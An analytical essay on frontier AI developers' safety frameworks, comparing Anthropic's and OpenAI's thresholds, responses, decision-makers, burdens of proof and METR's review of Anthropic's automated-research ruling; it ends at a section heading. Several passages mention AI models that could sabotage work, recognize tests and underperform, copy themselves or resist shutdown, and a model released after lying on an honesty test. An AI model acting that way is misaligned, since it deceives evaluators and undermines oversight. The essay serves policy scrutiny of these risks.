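> The evaluation team runs the biology test on the company's most capable model on the first working day of every second month. If the model scores 44 or more, or the team is more than a week late with the test, the head of safeguards starts work on the listed misuse filters and protections for the model's weights within one working day, and finishes them within four months of the test date. Six named engineers leave their other projects for this work, with a budget that the board approved in January. If the model scores 64 or more before an outside reviewer has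 confirmed that the safeguards work, the head of computing stops training within 24 hours, without asking for approval. If the head of computing does not act, the system stops the run at the deadline. The company does not release a model that scores 44 or more until the reviewer has confirmed the safeguards. Only the chief scientist and the head of safety, acting together, can override these rules. They must record their evidence and their estimate of the remaining danger, and the override expires at the next test. The company tells the board about every trigger, override and missed deadline within two working days, and tells the regulator within 15. It publishes the dates and the outcome within 90 days.

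An auditor with the test reports and the override file could mark each step as done, late, overridden or forgotten. To check the original promise, the auditor would first have to ask the company what it had meant by "approach" and "in good time", and the company would already know the model's score when it answered.

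## What frontier AI developers commit to do

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published anything in its current framework as specific as the invented rule, which has a test, a score, an owner, deadlines and a default. Both companies describe dangerous capabilities in detail, including how much training a person would have before the model helped them. They are less specific about what they will do once a model has those capabilities, and they rarely say how soon they will do it.

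The table covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15. Both appear to be the latest versions. For Anthropic, the table includes only what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Promised response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections, such as misuse filters, vetted access and security controls | Required safeguard |
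| Anthropic: novel weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team that is designing a new weapon | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Required safeguard |
| Anthropic: sabotage by the model | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Published report |
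| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's researchers, or help double the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, assess alignment, and report on the results | Required work and a published report |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Help novices create known threats | Meet the High standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before outside release | Required safeguard |
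| OpenAI: High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misbehavior by the model before large-scale internal use | Required safeguard |
| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Help every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Meet the High standard for security | Required safeguard |
| OpenAI: Critical, all three areas | For example, attack many well-defended systems unaided, or fully automate AI research | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards | Halt |

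OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some dangerous abilities against the tools available in a fixed year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares against what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a dangerous model might seem harmless because competitors' models were just as dangerous.

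OpenAI also lists "research categories" that it doesn't yet consider ready for thresholds, and it gives only a "potential response" for each. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the potential response is to heighten safeguards and "consider further actions" in consultation with the US government. For a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, the potential response is to make this capability a tracked category. OpenAI would then have to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards after it already had such a model.

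### A halt until somebody writes a standard

OpenAI had not defined safeguards for any of its three Critical thresholds when it wrote them. Its only response was to halt development, except that for biology and chemistry it also promised to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, also left safeguards undefined but let the company choose them case by case. A halt is a better placeholder because it delays the company until it has worked out what to do.

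But OpenAI can also end the halt itself. Read alone, the instruction lets it resume development once it has "specified" suitable safeguards, even if they don't exist yet. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development, so specifying them shouldn't be enough. Still, OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. Because its most valuable project is halted in the meantime, it has a strong incentive to write the standard quickly and some incentive to make it easy to meet.

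OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it promised to "evolve" the framework, and on September 1 it designated its Astra model as the first to reach Critical in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before training continues. In November, it described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in another post. The promised update to the 2025 framework still does not appear to have come out, so readers have to piece together OpenAI's current practice from that document and several later posts.

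### Who decides at OpenAI

The first evidence comes from automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the results are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the capability threshold. If they are above, the group can decide that the model has reached the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI sets no time limit for a deep dive and doesn't expressly promise to delay a launch until one is finished.

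The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. OpenAI specifies that its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, but if the chief executive overrules the group, these rules don't require a separate written explanation of why the group was wrong or a date when the decision expires. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarize or redact it. An outsider might therefore learn why OpenAI released a model without learning that its own advisers had objected.

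OpenAI's framework has a rough equivalent of an alert threshold. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. This is sensible, but it isn't tied to a score or date, so nobody could show that the work had started late. The only regular deadline in the framework is for OpenAI to review the document at least once a year.

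### A second OpenAI framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The new framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

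The newer document sorts capabilities into three tiers. The third tier for cyberattacks matches the Critical threshold almost word for word but doesn't require a halt. Under a general rule for every tier, OpenAI won't deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The document gives no number for acceptable risk. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better approach than testing beforehand.

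The two frameworks apply together, so the halt remains in force. But the halt appears in the document that OpenAI describes as its own approach, while the one written for regulators relies on a judgment about remaining risk.

The governance framework is clearer on uncertain results. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It gives this as an example of past caution but doesn't promise to do the same every time.

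### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic has dropped its original policy's commitment to pause. Since February 2026, it has listed its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, citing a collective action problem among developers. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

For known weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it recommends for all developers. It recommends that a developer give a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, and expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

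Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments are much further apart for automated research. It recommends that developers show that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It also says developers should be able to restrain their own staff, including the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security, and to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It also promises to make its own attempts to break its safeguards more effective than those of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

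An auditor could check most of that work. But Anthropic could complete every project and still be unable to keep out a determined government. It would have kept its promise to do the work, even though the model would be no safer from theft than before the threshold was reached.

Anthropic doesn't say in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, or exactly which safeguards will be enough. It wants developers to make a case for safety instead, because it has found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It acknowledges that one company's idea of a good case may be very different from another's. To solve this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such a case and whether the case is adequate.

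### Two thresholds that are hard to pin down

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most precise of its four. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and methods three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the speed, a year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

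To meet the doubling test, progress must be twice both the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much and the rate expected without AI's help. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to 40 percent of its earlier best, but AI systems doing research triple it. Progress is then at 120 percent of its earlier best, and AI accounts for two-thirds of it, but the test isn't met. Anthropic clarified this in July, reasoning that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is fair as a description of speed, but the company would by then depend heavily on AI systems for research. None of the measures for this threshold would be due unless the model could also replace the whole research staff.

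The threshold for novel weapons has changed too. The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered models that could significantly help groups such as a moderately funded team with expert backing make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing anyone could therefore have crossed only the old threshold.

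### Risk Reports

Anthropic's main regular duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly released model and the riskiest internal ones. In it, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what the models can do and the safeguards in place, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Its policy would usually allow it to proceed even if it reported that it did not meet them.

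The safeguards described in a report are only partly binding. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices consistent with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

A report may describe Anthropic as it was 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after the first report's cutoff, it could wait about seven months to disclose the change.

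New models follow a faster procedure. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of the risks. For an internal model that could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a long internal debate would delay the analysis without breaking the rule.

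A deadline with a fixed start makes even small lapses visible. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends largely on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic also judges that the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This partly answers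 Painter's question about what pressing for government action would involve, although Anthropic sets no minimum for these efforts.

Anthropic requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own findings. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the executives may already have made their decision, so the review is more likely to affect the next one. Anthropic wants to move reviews earlier and calls the practice an experiment.

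Anthropic's oversight arrangements are more definite than what developers first offered. METR compared three early policies, and in each the developer said it intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic now has named bodies with specific powers, at least 200 employees who can read the full report, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, though not on whether its decisions were good.

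### The Roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The roadmap is meant to make departments with other priorities help with safety work, as Karnofsky believes the earlier policy did. Anthropic may change a goal, but says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. If it misses a goal, it has to say so in a Risk Report.

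In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals: launching its moonshot security projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both are early steps, since launching a project doesn't make a model harder to steal. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way, which should make its progress easier to judge.

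A Roadmap of this kind can get safeguards built before they are needed, and it avoids arguments about whether a test result counts. But if the work is late when a dangerous model arrives, the Roadmap requires Anthropic only to report the delay.

### When a competitor goes ahead without safeguards

OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Anthropic's competitor clauses instead set out when it will match others or wait.

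| Situation | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It may lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
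| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything |

To use its clause, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to back this up. The public acknowledgment makes the clause much better than a quiet exception. But the adjustment has no expiry date, so OpenAI wouldn't have to restore its safeguards if the other developer later improved.

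OpenAI argues that once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, its own safeguards can prevent less harm. How much less depends on whether attackers can switch to the other model. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty can use a competitor's model, which stops 20 percent of them, and the other 40 can only use OpenAI's, which stops 95 percent. Then 48 + 2 = 50 people get help. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards until they stop only half of its 40 users, the total rises to 48 + 20 = 68, although its model is still far more protective than the competitor's. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but to apply it OpenAI would need to know who can use which model.

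OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it makes routine judgments about whether safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards for a new model because similar models are already available, without OpenAI formally using the clause or announcing that it had done so.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on how much influence the company would lose by pausing and whether it would use that influence well. It also applies better to misuse than to accidents. An attacker who can't use one model may switch to another, but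 a competitor's unsafe model doesn't make Anthropic's own model any less likely to sabotage its work.

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. A model that could help design a novel weapon but not automate research wouldn't trigger either promise. The promises also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor careful competitors. Nor do they apply if Anthropic can't get good evidence about its competitors, which it expects to happen often. In those cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing if that made its models safer, but it doesn't promise to.

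## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

None of these promises takes effect until someone decides that a model has crossed a threshold. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives make the final decision, and their own company bears the burden if they decide it has.

One test score is rarely enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The frameworks describe most dangerous abilities in words, such as significantly helping people with basic training, and a company has to judge whether a model has them from benchmark scores, trials with novices or experts, and the opinions of its staff. These can disagree, and someone has to decide how much each result counts. In the studies of novices from early 2026, AI models helped people greatly with biology problems on a computer but had no clear effect on their work in a laboratory.

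Staff opinions are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, based partly on a survey of its employees. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the rating, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model.

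### Two burdens of proof

A company can choose to act only when tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or whenever the tests fail to rule it out. Suppose the invented company's model scores 77 on the biology test. The company believes danger begins at 80, and a result can be up to 6 points too high or too low, so the true score is between 71 and 83.

If the company requires proof of danger, it does nothing yet, because the true score could be below 80. It would act only at a result of 86 or more. If it requires proof of safety, it acts at any result of 74 or more, so it acts now. A model that improves by 5 points a month takes about 2.4 months to get from 74 to 86, and by then its true score could be as high as 92. The alert threshold of 44 in the earlier example was based on requiring proof of safety, since it allowed for the full 6 points of error.

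More evidence may not resolve the disagreement. Suppose six of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, compared with four of 20 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's effect runs from halving the success rate to multiplying it by 4.5. A manager who requires proof of danger can accurately say that the trial found no clear effect, and one who requires proof of safety can accurately say that it didn't rule out a large one.

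Neither kind of proof is complete in practice, so the company has to choose a probability at which to act. If the test's errors follow a bell curve and 95 percent of them are within 6 points, a result of 77 means about a 16 percent chance that the true score is 80 or more. In the earlier example, where a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and a hold would do 10, a hold was worthwhile above a 10 percent chance of danger. At 16 percent, the company should hold this model. If the company's only possible response were a halt that did 60 units of harm, it should wait for stronger evidence.

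The burden of proof also affects how carefully a company wants to measure. A company that must act unless it can rule out danger benefits from a more precise test, because with a threshold of 80 and an error of only 2 points, a result of 77 would clear the model. If it has to act only on proof of danger, a less precise test postpones the response, since with an error of 10 points no result below 90 would count as proof.

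Even a precise test may give a falsely low score if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. To rule out a capability, testers also need evidence that the model did not underperform.

### Anthropic's finding in August

Anthropic published that report on August 14, and it covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report includes Model 2, an unreleased model that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

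Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report. The version in force since July 8 clarifies that the pace of progress must be double both its earlier best and what it would be without AI. This mainly affects a company whose other sources of progress are declining. There is no sign that Anthropic was in that position, so the change probably didn't decide the August ruling. Still, the wording was only a week old on the date Anthropic applied it to, which gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious.

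Anthropic ruled that it had not reached the threshold. The public version of its report acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. The ruling was reasonable for a company that acts only on proof of a doubling. If Anthropic had promised to act unless it could rule out a doubling, its private statement that a factor above two seemed plausible would have been enough to trigger the response.

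Better test scores could not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic rated the risk as "low" in August, but was less confident in that rating than it had been in February.

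### METR's review

METR had unusual access when it examined the ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free. It read the private version of the report and saw scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models.

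In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. METR also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

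METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Yet METR didn't conclude that Anthropic had ruled wrongly. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

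A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated the pace three months later. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 with the pace since then, using figures that Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report.

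| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures neither show a doubling nor rule one out. They also don't measure exactly what the policy requires. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The policy avoids this problem by using the fastest sustained period as its baseline.

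AI's contribution is even harder to determine. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the main estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast as before, and the actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. If the policy's "rate expected without AI" includes factors other than AI, the increase is well short of a doubling. But the policy also requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that other factors may contribute. Careful readers could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

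In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Brinsa explains that it is weak evidence of the company's pace because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

Readers can't check much of this reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to specify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check,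 but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a fair reason to keep a training method secret, but it less clearly justifies withholding the central estimate in the private Risk Report, which METR was later able to discuss in public.

### A threshold met by forecast

Within a week of METR's review, Anthropic changed its ruling in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner compares successive versions of the prospectus.

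| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August 14 | AI has not yet sped up research by a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | The company may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| November 2 | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
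| November 10 | The company has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two entries are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast is enough. Zinner sees good reason to count forecasts, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time it shows up on benchmarks, and a company that waits for the results will respond late.

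But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a benchmark trend. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the ruling in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Preparing a prospectus may have forced Anthropic to address the question, since investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. METR's review may also have contributed, although Anthropic had warned of an imminent crossing three days before METR published.

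The consequences are still vague. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Before the ruling, it had already finished one of the tasks that its policy attaches to this threshold, so that task could not be late whatever the ruling was. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on October 6 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target, and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders in its bug bounty programs.

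### The incentive not to declare a trigger

A costly response gives a company a reason to rule that nothing has triggered it. Suppose again that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and that its developer expects to bear a tenth of this. If the response would prevent all the harm, the chance of danger at which it becomes worthwhile is very different for society and for the company:

| Cost of the response | Worthwhile for society above | Worthwhile for the company above |
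|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | Never |

When the response costs 1, the gap between the two is only 9 percentage points, and a conscientious manager may well overlook it. When the response costs 10, the company gains nothing by declaring a trigger, even if the model is certainly dangerous. This incentive can affect the ruling even if nobody lies, because staff can ask for another analysis, choose a stricter baseline or describe 1.97 as less than two.

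Anthropic's history fits this account fairly well. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities when the policy would otherwise have required a pause. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026, and in November it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, which triggered a response that doesn't involve a halt. According to Webull, Anthropic also said in its August report it was acting as though its models could significantly help people obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. For known weapons, the policy's response is mostly to keep protections Anthropic already has, so it had little to lose by being cautious.

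There are other explanations. The November models were more capable than the February ones, so Anthropic might have declared the threshold met under the old policy too. And if only the burden of the response mattered, the company would probably have declared it met in August, when the response was already much less burdensome than a pause. It may have held back because it worried about how customers, regulators or competitors would react, or because it believed its estimate.

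Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed it. If so, the threshold has little effect in either case, because the company relies on its own sense of danger. A preset threshold is most useful when that sense is wrong, and a company that makes exceptions whenever a crossing looks harmless gives up this protection.

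### Outside rulings, numerical rules and cheaper responses

The most direct remedy is to have someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's work shows that outsiders can find things a company misses or plays down, such as the miscounted survey answer and the 1.97. In May, METR also warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large speedup before full automation, which became the central issue in August. But Anthropic's policy did not require the company to adopt METR's opinion.

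A binding outside ruling would still depend on what the company lets the outsider see and publish. METR's terms have varied:

- For a review of four developers in early 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.
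- In November, Anthropic could redact but METR could report that it had done so, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

Outside evaluators have interests too. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could cost it future access, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. The review also appeared almost four months after the July cutoff, which is a long time if the pace of progress has doubled. Giving evaluators permanent access could avoid some of that delay, but the ambiguity would remain, since METR's own team didn't agree unanimously on the October estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, concluded from it that Anthropic appeared to have crossed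 the threshold already.

A numerical rule leaves less room for argument. For example, Anthropic could have promised to declare the threshold met once the upper end of a 95 percent interval passed 2. The October figure of 2.8 would have triggered that rule. But the rule would have to specify the baseline, the benchmarks and the method, because METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices. Including all developers' models would have lowered the main estimate to 1.4.

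Fixing these details in advance is also risky, because benchmarks saturate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A rule written around last year's tests may therefore stop working just as models become dangerous. It would also miss the acceleration that Anthropic's forecast was meant to catch, since a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after it has happened. A company could keep the numerical rule as a minimum, so that crossing the number always triggers the response and executives can declare a trigger earlier but never later.

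A company has little reason to spend months disputing whether its model has crossed a threshold if the first required response is only a report. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 4.6, when it prepared a sabotage risk report to comply with its policy. But a report doesn't stop a dangerous model from causing harm, and a company may feel it has done its part after publishing one.

The invented company could avoid this by linking the two burdens of proof to different responses. At 77, when it can't rule danger out, it restricts the model to vetted users and orders a better test, due within a month. If the new test is late or still doesn't rule danger out, the restriction stays and the company stops training more capable models. Because the uncertainty now limits its business every day, the company has a reason to resolve it.

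## How often crossed thresholds have led to action

At least eight times from May 2025 to November 2026, a model first reached one of its developer's published thresholds, or the developer could no longer rule out that it had. The table counts each threshold once per company because later models usually run under the safeguards built for the first one, and counting them too would partly measure how often a company releases models.

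| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Promised response | What the company did | In place before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, not ruled out | ASL-3 misuse filters and security | Applied both | Yes |
| Mid-2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | No specific safeguard at this stage | Added safeguards and tested more often | Unclear |
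| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | High, biology and chemistry | Misuse safeguards and stronger security | Applied them | Yes |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Help with weapons of mass destruction, not ruled out | Misuse safeguards and stronger security | Applied them | Yes |
| August 2025 | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Lying in more than 50% of cases on an honesty test | No release | Released the model | No |
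| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber, not ruled out | Misuse safeguards, stronger security, and safeguards against misbehavior by the model in large-scale internal use | Applied the first two | Partly, and disputed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cyber | Halt to development | Paused some training and continued the rest | Partly |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, its research as a whole | Automated research | Security projects, logging and reports | Had finished one task beforehand | No deadline |

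The list covers Google's models only up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. Google made a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, available to everyone on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and assessed it against its thresholds in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If Argon was the first model to reach one of those thresholds, the list is missing a case.

### Safeguards that were ready at launch

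When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic used filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the filters.

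More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would have to send out an unusual amount of data, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice and block the transfer.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), ChatGPT Agent was the company's first release at the High level for biology. OpenAI introduced biosafety controls with it and later built similar monitoring for cyber. In the cyber version, a fast model flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower one checks whether each answer is safe to show.

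Google calls its dangerous levels "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and that Google needed more study to tell whether it had also reached the critical level. Google released the model with filters, monitoring for misuse and penalties for abusive accounts. Google's security already met the second of RAND's five levels, as its framework required. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that later analysis put Deep Think below the critical level, so Google had responded to a false alarm without having to withhold the model.

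Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. By August 2025, Google had added safeguards and was testing more often, but it didn't say in the Deep Think model card whether the safeguards were ready when it first released 2.5 Pro.

### A limit that xAI said did not apply

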